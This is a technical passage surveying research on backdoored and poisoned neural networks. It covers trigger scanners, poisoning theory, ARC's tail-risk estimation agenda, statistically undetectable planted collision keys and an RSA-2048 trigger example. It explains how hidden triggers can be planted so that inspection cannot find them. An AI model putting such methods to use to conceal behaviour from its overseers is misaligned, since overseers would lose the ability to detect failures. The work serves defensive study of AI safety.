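A poisoned model may reveal some of the poisoned examples it was trained on. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that language models memorise these examples especially strongly. Prompting a model with the special tokens that normally mark the parts of a conversation can make it output fragments of them, including the trigger. Microsoft built a scanner that uses these fragments and reports that it worked on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, with few false alarms. The scanner works best when the trigger always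 produces the same response.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a less favourable result. It sampled 512 unprompted texts from a model with a backdoor related to Harry Potter. Only one text was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it.

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested how well a defender can find triggers in about 800 backdoored models. The defender has the weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but has neither the training data nor a clean model for comparison. Gradient-guided searches never found the planted trigger, but they did find general-purpose strings that made the models misbehave without it. Trying candidates one by one ranked the planted trigger first in 14 of 28 cases, but the list of about 24,000 random tokens always included it. The test shows that a trigger often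 stands out once someone tries it. A defender without such a list might never try it, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives 10^25 possible five-token phrases.

A defender who can only run the model may have to test possible triggers one at a time. Hwang and Seok (2026), in *What Response Marginals Miss*, construct families of H possible models, each with its own single working trigger. If a query shows only whether the backdoor fired, finding the trigger takes H − 1 queries in the worst case, because each failed query rules out just one model. For 24 models this means 23 queries, even with unlimited computation between them. If the defender also sees which harmless label the model returns, 4 queries are enough for one family and 7 for another. A catastrophe detector gives only yes-or-no answers, so a defender who relies on one could need all H − 1 queries, though reading the weights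 might be faster.

Triggers that a network learns from examples are often imprecise, whereas changing a single bit of a signed message makes the signature invalid. Microsoft found that part of a trigger phrase is often enough to activate the backdoor. Hughes and colleagues trained a model with various phrases for Joe Biden as the trigger and found that the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama could also activate the backdoor, up to 97 percent of the time. This imprecision can make failures more common than the attacker intended, and so easier to find.

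### From a rule to a probability

Labelled triggers would still not give an estimate of the tail risk, because the reconstruction h in the proof is another trained network, and estimating how often it outputs 1 is the same problem as before. The function B(M_V, x) matches V as well as h does, and anyone who can run M_V and apply the test B can compute it without labelled examples. In tail-risk estimation, the catastrophe detector C corresponds to B. Reconstruction would help only if it produced a simpler description of the rule, such as a short list of strings, which the theorem does not guarantee.

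Small errors in the reconstruction can also make the estimate of a small risk far too high. The lowest false-alarm rate among the attacker's models for the sparse rule was 4 percent. If a reconstructed rule caught every trigger but had that same false-alarm rate, and real triggers made up 1 in a million inputs, it would flag about 4 percent of inputs and overestimate the risk by a factor of 40,000. Reducing the total error below the tail risk p takes, in the worst case, at least about d/p labelled examples for a class of VC dimension d. This is no fewer than the roughly 1/p runs that ordinary testing needs, on average, to produce a failure.

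If D consists of ordinary inputs and triggers are rare among them, a "reconstruction" that never reports a trigger has a tiny total error, so a guarantee of small total error doesn't rule out missing every trigger. If the attacker fills half of D with triggers, as in the experiment with number lists, accuracy on D doesn't show how often triggers occur in normal use.

### Failures that labels do not teach as a rule

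The other half of the theorem, that poisoning can't install a rule too hard to learn, does restrict attackers even if the defender has no examples. But the models trained on the dense rule memorised most of their training triggers without learning the rule. Kaneko's definition doesn't count this as installation, because it tests a model on new inputs. Memorisation may still be enough for an attacker who intends to use only the memorised triggers.

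There are about 10^48 possible lists of 16 such numbers, so a random list would match one of 10,000 memorised triggers with a probability below 10^−43. The models in the experiment were easier to detect than this suggests, because they also fired on 8 to 30 percent of new non-triggers. An attacker who used only a few triggers and many harmless examples might produce a model that fires on fewer non-triggers, but the experiment did not test this.

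*A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) proves that a learning problem's memorisation capacity determines how vulnerable it is to backdoor attacks. Memorisation capacity is roughly the capacity to fit arbitrary labels on unusual inputs while remaining accurate on ordinary ones. The paper also shows that, under certain assumptions, a form of training designed to make models resist altered inputs can reveal poisoned examples if the dataset contains enough of them.

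Training text can also describe a rule instead of teaching it through labelled examples. For example, a document could give a public key and describe how a model should respond to messages signed with the matching secret key. The definition of poisoning excludes such cases, where information about V enters through the content of the text. It also excludes ordinary text containing public constants from which a model might build a trigger. The theorem doesn't settle whether training would turn such a description into behaviour, which is an empirical question.

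In subliminal learning, a student model trained on a teacher model's outputs picks up one of the teacher's traits, even though the outputs are unrelated to that trait. The theorem doesn't cover this kind of transfer because it assumes that training and test inputs come from the same distribution.

*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) adds that poisoned examples may have little or no effect alone but create a backdoor when mixed with clean examples of the same kind. A model trained only on poisoned examples may associate the trait with the whole task, whereas adding clean examples lets it learn that the trait depends on the trigger. An inspector who trains a test model on only the suspicious part of a dataset could therefore miss a backdoor that the full dataset would produce.

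## Giving the estimator the record of training

An inspector with the complete training record can follow a run from the first random weights to the last step, instead of studying the finished network or a suspicious part of the data. The record greatly reduces the computation needed to find some facts. It adds no information about the tail risk, because the weights, the catastrophe detector and the distribution D already determine that risk. The algorithm, data and seed likewise determine every intermediate state of the weights, apart from the hardware's rounding errors.

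The generator example, in which a network fails on x when G(x) equals a stored string y, shows how much computation the record can save. If the secret is 128 bits long, someone who has only y may need up to 2^128 evaluations of G to find out whether any input produces it. If the record contains the secret k, one evaluation is enough.

The record's usefulness therefore depends on how long someone may spend studying it. In the "train and explain" version of the matching sampling principle, an explaining algorithm E may take about as long as training did. That is enough time to repeat every calculation in the run and do a similar amount of new work, but not to search through 2^128 secrets. E turns the record into advice π, and the estimator uses θ and π.

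### Selection leaves a trail

*Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* ends with the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) reason for thinking that this is enough time. ARC imagines a model that acts catastrophically whenever its input satisfies a particular 3-CNF formula F. Computing the exact risk is infeasible for a large F. ARC considers the product of the clause probabilities a reasonable estimate if someone drew F at random, but far too low if someone selected F because many inputs satisfy it.

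In that case, however, training selected F within its own computing budget, so it must have used information that distinguishes F from a random formula. ARC calls this an "existence proof" that a process as efficient as training can have the information needed for a better estimate. ARC hopes to run a second process alongside training. This process would start by treating the network as random, then update its estimate to include all the information that went into producing the network.

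The record of training can change the estimate greatly. For example, a formula might have 100 variables and 500 clauses, each about three different variables. If the clauses are random, about 13 of the 2^100 settings satisfy the formula on average, which is a risk of about 10^−29. But T might instead pick a secret setting first, then draw random clauses and discard any that the secret setting breaks, until it has 500. This makes other settings more likely to satisfy the formula too. A setting always satisfies a clause if it agrees with the secret one on all three variables, and otherwise satisfies it with probability 6/7. Summing over all settings gives an average of about 1.3 million satisfying settings, or a risk of about 10^−24. Knowing how T selected the clauses therefore raises the estimate by a factor of 100,000, even if the secret setting remains unknown.

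ARC's argument shows that training had the relevant information, but not that another algorithm can recognise that information in the record and turn it into a probability in about the same time. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) separates two bets behind the plan. One is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, so that careful analysis of the mechanism eventually agrees with experiment. The mathematician Timothy Gowers calls a form of this belief the no-coincidence principle. ARC illustrates it with random reversible circuits, which shuffle all possible strings of N bits. For three bits, a random shuffle leaves all eight strings in place with a probability of 1 in 40,320, and for larger N the probability is far smaller. If a large circuit leaves every string in place, there is presumably a structural reason, such as its second half undoing its first.

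The other bet is that explaining a phenomenon is not much harder than finding it. The parallel process depends on this, because it has only about as much time as training. Christiano's evidence is the history of mathematics, in which people have found thousands of surprising patterns by hand and reliably explained them by hand. Gradient descent finds much more complex patterns, and ARC hopes it can also find their explanations. Christiano thinks explanations very likely exist, but gives this bet about the effort of finding them less than even odds.

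### Random and planted strings

The generator example is a simple test of the argument. If T copies y directly from the random bits of the seed, the record shows no selection, so it gives no basis for an estimate other than the average risk of 2^−2n.

Similarly, the average for formulas with random clauses may be a poor guide to an individual case. Most random formulas with 100 variables and 500 clauses have no satisfying setting, but a minority have so many that the average is 13. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) tolerates errors of this kind. In *Competing with sampling*, it says that advice should report only the features of θ that the training process is responsible for, not those that arose by chance. This assumes a certified seed, since a trainer who chose y and passed it off as random would leave the same record.

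Now suppose T draws an n-bit secret k from the seed and stores y = G(k), and the record includes k. E can copy k into the advice, and the estimator can check that G(k) equals y. This confirms one failure, which contributes 2^−n to the risk. With no evidence about the other inputs, the estimator still assumes that each produces y with probability 2^−2n, which adds only about 2^−2n in total. For n = 40, the check takes one evaluation of G and raises the estimate from 2^−80 to just over 2^−40, a factor of about a trillion.

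The record has this effect only because T computed G(k) during the run. If a dangerous y was already in the algorithm or the data when the run began, k need not appear anywhere in the record.

### A network selected for its luck

Training can also produce an unusual network by trying many and keeping one. Suppose T draws a million candidates and keeps the one with the highest average output. Suppose each candidate behaves like a random function on 20-bit inputs, equally likely to output 0 or 1 on each. A candidate's average over all 2^20 inputs is then typically within about 0.0005 of one half. The highest of a million such averages will be nearly five times as far from one half, at about 0.502.

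The winning network is an ordinary random function whose average happened to be high, so nothing in its structure explains the excess. The record includes the search, so E can copy the average that T measured. But E has no short argument for that number, because the only evidence is the network's output on about a million inputs. ARC describes a search of this kind in *Competing with sampling* and concludes that E can only assert that the network is unlucky, and that the estimator can only accept this without justification.

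ARC accepts this because the guarantee it wants concerns the estimator and E together. That guarantee already covers accuracy on average over seeds when E supplies the advice, so checking the advice separately would add nothing. In the case of the lucky network, a rule against unverifiable advice would also force the estimator to ignore a correct answer. ARC applies the same reasoning to the version of its conjecture in which θ can be any weights. If the advice may include the fact that a brute-force search selected θ, it may also include the fact that an all-knowing adversary did.

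Another option is to require verifiable advice and give the estimator more time. According to ARC, it would then need |θ| times as long, where |θ| is the length of the weights in bits. Random functions illustrate why. Among all 2^|θ| possible networks, the largest squared distance between a network's average output and one half is roughly |θ| times the typical one. For n-bit inputs, always answering one half is therefore as accurate as sampling with N runs, provided N is below about 2^n/|θ|. For larger N, |θ| times as much computing is enough to run the network on every input and find the exact average. ARC doubts this would be feasible for a real model, since a trillion parameters would mean a factor of at least a trillion.

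Searching through K candidates is a much weaker form of selection than choosing among all possible networks. The same calculation gives a factor of about 2 ln K, or 28 for a million candidates, which might be tolerable. But gradient descent does not search a list of candidates, so it is unclear what K would be for ordinary training.

Advice that lowers the tail-risk estimate is also harder to verify than advice that raises it. If E reports that a network fails unusually often, it can list a few failing inputs for the estimator to run. No short list of inputs can confirm that T selected the network because it fails unusually rarely, which is the claim developers have the most reason to make.

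Trusting E also means trusting whoever runs it. A developer can apply E to its own training runs as they happen, but an outsider needs an authentic record and has to run E again, which may take as much computing power as training the model.

### One trained layer

ARC has tried its plan on one kind of trained network. The network has n_0 inputs, a very wide hidden layer of n_1 units and a single output, with activation functions at the hidden layer and the output. The first-layer weights W are random and fixed. Gradient descent trains only the second-layer weights v, one for each hidden unit, to match a target function. ARC first wants an estimator that, given suitable advice, does better than sampling for every possible v, on average over W. It then wants an algorithm that produces this advice from the full transcript of training in linear time.

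This guarantee would average over honest draws of W, so it would not cover a network whose hidden layer someone had tampered with, as in the random-features backdoor.

Cumulant propagation, ARC's method for random networks, does not work here. For some choices of v, the largest cumulants are high-order, and dropping them may ruin the estimate.

ARC instead works with the function f that maps the input to the value just before the output's activation function. An estimator could calculate the network's average output from the mean, variance and higher cumulants of f. A high-degree polynomial approximates f well, and ARC writes this polynomial as a sum of Hermite polynomials, which are uncorrelated when the inputs are Gaussian. The degree-1 coefficients form a list of n_0 numbers, the degree-2 coefficients form an n_0-by-n_0 matrix, and the degree-d coefficients form a d-dimensional table,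 or tensor, with n_0^d entries.

These tensors determine all the cumulants of f. The variance is a weighted sum of their squared entries. Higher cumulants require joining three or more tensors by multiplying entries with matching indices and adding up the products, and there are infinitely many such combinations. The estimator therefore needs both the tensors and a way to add up the combinations.

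ARC supplies the tensors to the estimator as advice. The advice can be about as long as v, which is enough to hold every tensor the estimator needs as long as it competes with fewer than n_1 samples. For example, with 100 inputs and 2 million hidden units, the degree-3 tensor fits because it has 1 million entries, but the degree-4 tensor has 100 million and does not fit. Each hidden unit contributes a fixed pattern to every tensor, multiplied by that unit's weight in v, so each training step changes the tensors in a simple way. ARC believes that an algorithm can learn the tensors in parallel with gradient descent.

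The sum over combinations was only partly solved when ARC described this work in 2025. The algorithm has time to approximate the sum by brute force if the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input, but if the layer is only large, it has to identify which combinations contribute almost nothing. A combination can contribute substantially only if every tensor in it has a large operator norm, which measures how much the tensor can amplify what it multiplies. The algorithm can therefore drop a combination as soon as it reaches a tensor with a small norm.

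Even a complete solution would be a weak test of the parallel-explanation argument, because with W fixed, training only finds the best weighted sum of random features. It cannot create new features or add a hidden computation in a deeper layer. ARC lists deeper networks, training both layers and other input distributions among possible next steps. It also says the algorithm may be slower than sampling in practice, because it is likely to be complicated.

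### The 2026 agenda

*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an essay ARC published in mid-2026, gives a newer account of these plans. Michael Winer wrote it and speaks only for himself. The training record is still central. In Winer's account, developers detect structure as training adds it to the weights, convert it into advice, estimate the probability of catastrophe, and then train the model to reduce that estimate.

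The advice should include every fact that the model learns, whether a scientific fact, such as that certain chemicals improve refrigerators but destroy the ozone layer, or a rule of thumb about promising moves in the game of Go. If the model relies on a fact in a harmful plan, the estimator can then take that fact into account, even if no human knows it. Winer thinks it is probably possible to extract all these facts during training, though not from a finished model. Some people ask whether this amounts to training a second model that is certain to be honest, and Winer calls that description "very loosely correct".

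Winer's best guess is that advice should be a form of compression. ARC's earlier *Competing with sampling* sketches one version, in which the advice is a shorter program that quickly rebuilds the weights θ. The estimator checks that the program rebuilds θ, then analyses the program instead of the weights. The hope is that any structure that could mislead an estimator also allows a shorter description. The shortest fast program would then have no structure left, so a method designed for random networks could handle it.

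A planted string fits this idea well, because the n bits of k and a short program for G are enough to rebuild the 2n bits of y. The network that T selected for its luck fits less well, because "the highest of a million candidates" is a short description, but rebuilding the network from it means repeating the search. Winer discusses a similar difficulty with AlphaZero, a neural network that learned board games without any training data. A short program containing the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed can reproduce AlphaZero exactly, but it takes as long to run as training did. Winer suggests that the advice might consist of this program and a series of longer but faster ones.

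These ideas are still tentative. Winer admits ARC does not fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type, and says continued failure to find good toy examples would be "a huge red flag". The earlier sketch also did not settle whether an explaining process would have time to find the compression while training finds θ.

Analysing the weights cannot show how often people ask for help with homework, and Winer accepts that one has to learn such facts about the inputs from samples. Gradient descent has heavily optimised the model to look good to people, and quite possibly to fool them, but nothing has optimised the outside world in this way, except where someone has poisoned the data.

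Samples can also be more useful for learning about the inputs than for testing the model. Suppose a model fails whenever one input quantity exceeds 4. We know that the quantity follows a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, but we don't know that its mean is 0. The true risk of failure is about 3 in 100,000. If we run the model on 10,000 samples and count failures, the typical error is almost twice the risk itself. If we instead use the samples to estimate the mean and calculate the probability of exceeding 4 from it, the typical error is about 4 percent of the risk. This improvement depends on knowing that the distribution is Gaussian, which we rarely know for real data.

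### What an explanation may take for granted

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has changed its mind about how to treat regularities in a network's behaviour that come from the outside world. ARC's blog points readers to a series of posts by David Matolcsi, who used to work there, on the obstacles to its plans. He gives the example of a language model that continues "Barack" with "Obama". The reason lies in American history, so an explanation of the network has to treat the pattern as a brute fact. But if the explanation also treats the model's good behaviour on request as a brute fact, it won't show whether the model behaves well only as a strategy.

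A model might learn that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without learning any theory that connects the two. An explanation that derives both facts from gravity seems better than one that lists them separately, so a search for good explanations might use its whole budget rediscovering Newton's physics, which training never had to find. That would undermine the claim that explaining a network takes about as much work as training it. ARC's answer at the time was again that the explanation need only contain as much knowledge as the model does, but Matolcsi could not see how to make this precise.

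The explaining process also has to spend its limited time on the parts of the network that could conceal a catastrophe, a problem Matolcsi calls capacity allocation. One idea was to start from the catastrophe detector and work backwards to whatever affects its output, but Matolcsi reports that ARC had no actual plan for doing so.

A possible reply is that a well-chosen objective for explanations might work, because gradient descent already solves a similar problem without anyone specifying which facts a model should memorise and which it should derive from general rules. However, gradient descent favours whatever improves performance in training, and an explanation also has to account for a hidden aim that makes no difference to performance.

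ARC answered Matolcsi in 2026 with a bolder position. It now expects to explain everything about a purely computational system, and to accept facts without explanation only when they concern data from an unknown source. For example, an estimator should be able to work out how much less often a chess program wins after losing its queen, and do so more accurately than by playing out games. ARC had previously been willing to take the value of a queen as given.

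On this view, a single piece of advice, about as long as the weights, should capture all the structure that training built and help answer any typical question about the model, so there is no need to allocate capacity among facts about the network. The advice leaves out unstructured details, and the estimator works through more of these as it gets more computing time. A very specific question, which takes n bits to state, may need another n bits of advice.

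The reply concedes that ARC did not have a clear view of these questions in 2025, and that its new position makes the whole programme look considerably more ambitious. A form of the allocation problem also remains, because ARC still has to decide which facts about the data to model. It proposes to learn everything about the data that matters for predicting the training loss, because the model learned by reducing that loss. ARC has worked less on this part and has not settled how to combine facts about the data with the analysis of the network. But the claim is now easier to test, because ARC can no longer excuse a failure to explain a computation by calling the result a brute fact.

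ARC cannot yet fully explain even the simplest trained networks. Christiano says that explaining the models in AlgZoo, a collection of tiny networks for simple algorithmic tasks, would be a huge milestone. One of these models has just 432 parameters. He gives ARC about a 10 percent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. He also sees a significant chance that if the approach is going to fail, ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

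## Honest runs that contain failures nobody can find

If a trainer plants a failure during a run, the training record may contain the secret that triggers it. An honest run has no such secret, but the resulting network may still fail on some inputs, and finding one of them can be as hard as breaking a cryptosystem.

### A key that honest networks also have

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (ICML 2026) proves this for one class of networks. The first layer multiplies n input numbers by a matrix A with m rows, where m is much smaller than n. The entries of A are drawn independently from a Gaussian and stay fixed during training. Training can change the later layers in any way that doesn't shrink or stretch the differences between signals too much. The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

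The failure is a collision, meaning two different inputs that the network maps to almost the same output. In a face-recognition system, a collision might make two people indistinguishable. The backdoor key z is a list of n numbers, each +1 or −1, for which Az is almost zero. Since A(x + z) = Ax + Az, adding z to any input x barely changes the first layer's output. The later layers can't turn that tiny difference into a large one, so the same key gives a collision for every input.

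A dishonest trainer first picks z at random, then draws each row a of A from a Gaussian restricted to rows for which a · z lies within κ√n of zero, where κ is tiny. For an ordinary random row, a · z is typically about √n in size. The rest of the training is honest.

This procedure slightly favours matrices with many keys, because more choices of z can lead to them. It draws a matrix A with probability proportional to its Gaussian probability times N(A), the number of keys A has. If κ is at least a few times larger than 2^(−n/m), nearly all honest matrices have about the same number of keys, so the factor N(A) makes little difference. Almost no honest matrix has a key when κ is much smaller than that. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa prove that the honest and backdoored distributions differ by at most about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors.

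Suppose n = 10,000, m = 100 and κ = 2^−98. A key then changes each first-layer value by at most about 3 × 10^−28, while a random list of signs changes it by about 100. The bounds in the proof give a statistical distance of at most 0.13, so the probability of any event differs by at most 13 percentage points between honest and backdoored networks. Adding up the squares of the matrix's entries gives a simple test that does slightly better than guessing. The total averages about 999,900 for a backdoored matrix and 1,000,000 for an honest one, but it ordinarily varies by about 1,400.

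Any property that all the backdoored networks have, including having a key, must therefore hold for at least 87 percent of the honest ones. Restricting a guarantee to honest runs does not exclude these failures, although it does exclude the random-features backdoor networks, which honest runs practically never produce. A certified seed stops the trainer from choosing a key in advance, but the network probably still has one.

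A compressing layer must have collisions because it has fewer possible outputs than inputs. For example, a first layer that outputs 100 numbers of 32 bits each has at most 2^3,200 possible outputs, but there are 2^10,000 black-and-white images of 10,000 pixels.

If certain lattice problems are hard in the worst case, as the theorem assumes, then no efficient algorithm, even one that sees the whole network, can find a collision anywhere near as close as the ones a key gives. The best known efficient method for finding lists of signs achieves a κ of about √(m/n), or 0.1 in the example, about 10^28 times larger than the trainer's κ.

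The training record does not help find collisions either. Anyone with an honestly drawn A can run the rest of the training and produce a genuine record, so if the record made collisions easy to find, A alone would too. The theorem rules this out. An explaining algorithm E that takes about as long as training therefore can't find a key.

### What the experiments tested

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa trained a small network of this kind on Fashion-MNIST, which contains 70,000 greyscale images of clothing. Its first layer reduced 784 pixels to 256 numbers. A linear classifier using the network's output correctly identified about 89 percent of test images, compared with at most 84 percent for purely linear models, so the restrictions still allow useful learning. Adding a scaled-up key to a picture of an ankle boot changed the network's output much less than switching to a picture of another ankle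 boot did. To make room for the key, the researchers had to shift the pixel values towards grey, which reduced accuracy to about 86.5 percent.

For a network of this size, √(m/n) is 0.57, so the theorem gives little assurance that the backdoor is undetectable. The paper leaves a precise estimate for later work.

They also tried to find planted keys in single matrices with 100 columns and 10 to 30 rows. The best result from three search methods was roughly 200 to 400 million times further from zero than the planted key's result. A fourth method, the lattice algorithm LLL, recovered planted keys in matrices with up to 50 columns, but only when κ was extremely small. A standard statistical test detected nothing unusual about the rows of a backdoored matrix.

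These tests are evidence that planted keys are hard to find, but not that honest matrices of this size have similar keys. The experiments used a κ of about 10^−9 or less. With κ this small, an honest matrix with 10 rows and 100 columns has fewer than 10^−60 keys on average, so it almost certainly has none. The paper acknowledges that the honest and backdoored matrices are then statistically far apart, but considers it plausible that no efficient test can distinguish them. The claim about honest networks therefore depends on the theorem, which requires a larger κ.

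### Counting keys without finding one

It is easy to calculate how common the keys are. For a fixed list of signs z, a random row gives a value within κ√n of zero with probability q, which is about 0.8κ when κ is small. The m rows are independent, so z is a key with probability q^m, and the average number of keys is

𝔼[N(A)] = 2^n · q^m.

In the example with 10,000 inputs, the average is about 10^50 keys among about 10^3,010 possible lists of signs. The bound on the variance of N(A) also implies that the actual number of keys is within 50 percent of this average for at least 87 percent of honest matrices. Suppose D adds a random list of signs to an input, and the detector C flags the result if the list is a key. An estimator can then report a risk of q^m, or about 10^−2,960, without examining A, and will usually be right to within a factor of two.

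This works because each matrix has so many keys that the average describes nearly every matrix. But in the generator example, where a network fails on x if G(x) equals a random string y, the average number of failing inputs per network is about 2^−n. Almost every network has none, so we learn little from the average about the networks that do have some.

So even in honest runs, a network can have failures that defeat red-teaming, adversarial training and any other method that needs a failing input. Such failures do not give us the two families of networks needed to defeat an estimator, because those families must have different tail risks. Tail risk is a property of the weights, so families whose weights are statistically close must have nearly the same distribution of tail risks. A trainer who plants a key can cause collisions at will, but barely changes how often they occur by chance.

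The easy calculation assumes that training does not change A. If training changed A in a way that made some kinds of collision more likely, q^m could be badly wrong.

### The factors of RSA-2048

A hard problem can also enter a run as a constant that someone else generated beforehand. In Christiano's example, a model behaves well until its input contains the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a challenge to measure how hard factoring is. To check for them, the network only has to multiply two numbers and compare the product with the number stored in its weights. RSA-2048 is public, so it could be in the training text or the algorithm. If T had drawn two primes from the seed and multiplied them, the record would contain the factors, but here they appear nowhere in the record and nobody is known to have them.

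The frequency is easy to calculate here too. Suppose the two factors have 1,024 bits each and D draws random pairs of 1,024-bit strings. Exactly two of the 2^2,048 possible pairs pass the check, because the factors can come in either order. The risk is therefore 2^−2,047, or about 6 × 10^−617. An estimator that detects the multiplication can calculate this risk without factoring anything.

RSA-2048 had still not been factored at the start of December 2026, although the public factoring record had advanced twice in 16 days that September. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the factors of an 896-bit challenge number, found with the help of Anthropic's AI model Claude. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) adds that the computation used idle graphics processors and that RSA-2048 is still out of reach of ordinary computers. The tracking site *Is RSA broken?* attributes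 the year's records to faster engineering, not a mathematical breakthrough. It estimates that factoring RSA-2048 with the same method would take about 35 billion times as much work as RSA-896.

A large quantum computer would change this. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers* (Gidney, 2025) estimates that fewer than a million error-prone qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, would be enough to factor a number of that size, down from 20 million in a 2019 estimate. According to *4,099 Qubits*, proposals from 2026 reduce the figure to 100,000 or even 10,000, but nobody has built the designs they describe.

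On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that unreleased models had helped their researchers find weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but they did not name the algorithms. Two days earlier, bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026) had relayed a Financial Times report, based on two people familiar with the matter, that the findings did not break RSA-2048. In that report, "RSA-2048" means encryption with 2,048-bit keys, but a practical method for factoring such keys would also factor the challenge number.

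These forecasts matter because once someone publishes the factors, any user could paste them into a prompt to the model in the example.

### An explanation that exists but that nobody can write

Under the "train and explain" version of the matching sampling principle, every training algorithm T has an explaining algorithm E that produces good advice. Suppose T always installs the RSA-2048 check. The factors are two fixed numbers, so some E has them written into its code and copies them into the advice. This E is very fast, but nobody can write it today. A proof that a suitable E exists for every T might therefore leave developers without one they can use.

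With RSA-2048 this does little harm, because the estimator can calculate the frequency without the factors. It matters more if T installs a fixed string y from the generator example. If G can produce y, some E contains a secret k with G(k) = y. If G can't, some E has the fact that no such k exists built in. Either way, some E gives the right answer, so the statement "for every T there is an E" holds even if we require the estimate to be accurate as a ratio.

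If a single efficient procedure could turn the code of any such T into a suitable E, we could use it to tell the outputs of G from random strings. We would give it a T that installs any chosen string y, run the resulting E and the estimator, and check whether the estimated risk was zero. But no efficient algorithm can distinguish G's outputs from random strings if G is a good generator. So no efficient procedure can find a suitable E for every T, even though one can exist for every T.

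The time limit does not solve this problem, because the Alignment Research Center (ARC) allows E to take a constant factor longer than T. For one fixed T, that constant could be large enough for E to factor RSA-2048 by brute force. The limit restricts E only if the same constant applies to a whole family of training algorithms, or if someone fixes it in advance.

Cryptographers have the same difficulty with hash functions, which compress long messages into short strings. Every such function has collisions, which are pairs of messages with the same output. So for any particular function there is a short program that prints a collision, even if nobody knows how to write it. The usual solution is to fix the attacker's program first and then draw the hash function at random from a large family. Similarly, one could require a single E to work for most training algorithms drawn from a family, or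 require an explicit method for building E from T. ARC's informal picture of E working alongside T suggests such a method, but the formal statement is only that E exists.

### Distributions that nobody can sample

The Alignment Research Center wants to use its risk estimates in a form of adversarial training. One process would search for an input distribution D on which the model's estimated risk is high, while another would train the model to reduce that risk. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes a simple version in which D is a Gaussian and the search adjusts its mean and covariances. Such a D could cover failing inputs that nobody has found individually.

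This doesn't help with RSA-2048 if people must be able to sample from D. A sampler that produced the factors with probability r would factor the number after about 1/r attempts, so if factoring is infeasible, r must be tiny. Matolcsi, the former ARC researcher, objects that any distribution people construct in advance will give the factors an astronomically small probability. For example, if one prompt in a thousand contained a random pair of 1,024-bit numbers, the factors would add only about 6 × 10^−620 to the risk. Even with a perfect estimator, a training signal that small would be lost in the noise and would probably not change the model's behaviour.

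ARC's *Competing with sampling* says that the search must be able to consider distributions that are infeasible to sample from, and gives the RSA-2048 model as the reason. "Prompts that contain two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is RSA-2048" describes such a distribution. Nobody can write one of these prompts, but an estimator might detect that the condition in the description is the same as the one in the weights, and estimate that the model would nearly always fail on them. Developers could then train the behaviour out before anyone factored the number.

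However, nobody has shown how to do this in general. The risk on this distribution is a conditional probability:

P(failure | pq = N) = P(failure and pq = N) / P(pq = N),

where N is RSA-2048. With random pairs of numbers, the numerator and the denominator are both around 10^−616, so an estimator that calculated them separately would need each to be accurate as a ratio. The estimator can avoid this if it recognises that the two conditions are identical, but a real model might express its condition in a much less recognisable way.

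The search also has to produce the right description of the inputs. It might find N in the weights, but Matolcsi doubts that people can describe complicated distributions of realistic inputs, or predict which ones will cause failures, without a failing example to guide them. A model might also fail only after some future event that it has predicted from obscure social trends, in which case there would be no stored number to find. ARC hopes to cover such cases by giving the estimator all the information the model has about its future inputs, but has not yet worked out how.

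Another option is to monitor inputs as they arrive, which doesn't require anyone to predict the factors. ARC's proposed anomaly detector would flag an input if the model's action looked safe for a different reason than during training. Matolcsi agrees that this approach avoids the RSA-2048 problem.

### Secrets and public coins

Cryptography offers a precedent for restricting attention to processes that have no secrets. Differing-inputs obfuscation, a proposed way of disguising programs, would make two circuits look alike even if their outputs differ on some inputs, as long as no efficient algorithm can find such an input. Such an obfuscator could hide the difference between a harmless network and one with an unfindable failure. In the formal definition, a randomised algorithm called a sampler generates the two circuits and may also give the attacker auxiliary information.

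In 2014, Garg, Gentry, Halevi and Wichs argued that this kind of obfuscation is implausible if the auxiliary information can be anything. In their counterexample, the sampler has a secret signing key, and the two circuits differ only on messages with valid signatures. The attacker receives an obfuscated program that contains the key. When given a circuit, the program signs a short digest of it, runs the circuit on the signed digest and returns one bit of the output. The attacker can use this bit to tell the two circuits apart. But if the program's own obfuscation is good enough, the attacker never learns a signature and so cannot find an input on which the circuits differ.

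Auxiliary information also limits other kinds of obfuscation. Virtual black-box obfuscation requires that the disguised program reveal nothing beyond what one could learn by running it. In *The Impossibility of Obfuscation with Auxiliary Input or a Universal Simulator*, Bitansky, Canetti and colleagues (2014) proved that if the weaker indistinguishability obfuscation exists for all circuits, virtual black-box obfuscation is impossible for every family of pseudorandom functions when the attacker has auxiliary information.

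In 2015, Ishai, Pandey and Sahai proposed a weaker version of differing-inputs obfuscation called public-coin differing-inputs obfuscation. As *Towards Separating Computational and Statistical Differential Privacy* (2023) explains, the auxiliary information in this version is the complete list of the sampler's random bits. The obfuscator has to hide the difference between two programs only if someone who has all those bits still can't find an input that reveals it. The 2014 counterexample doesn't apply to this version, because its sampler's random bits reveal the signing key. This removes the known reason for doubting that public-coin obfuscators exist, but it doesn't prove that they do.

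A training algorithm is like a sampler, and publishing its seed is like revealing the sampler's random bits. If T draws a secret k and installs G(k), or picks a key z before drawing the matrix A, a complete and authentic record of the run contains the secret. But if A is drawn honestly, someone who sees every random bit used to draw it still can't find a collision. This corresponds to the public-coin case, so disclosing more about the run doesn't make its failures easier to find.

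The analogy is weaker for the training data. Internet text contains public keys and challenge numbers that other people generated with their own random bits. Publishing T's seed does not reveal those bits, so a constant such as RSA-2048 is more like auxiliary information from a sampler whose randomness stays secret.

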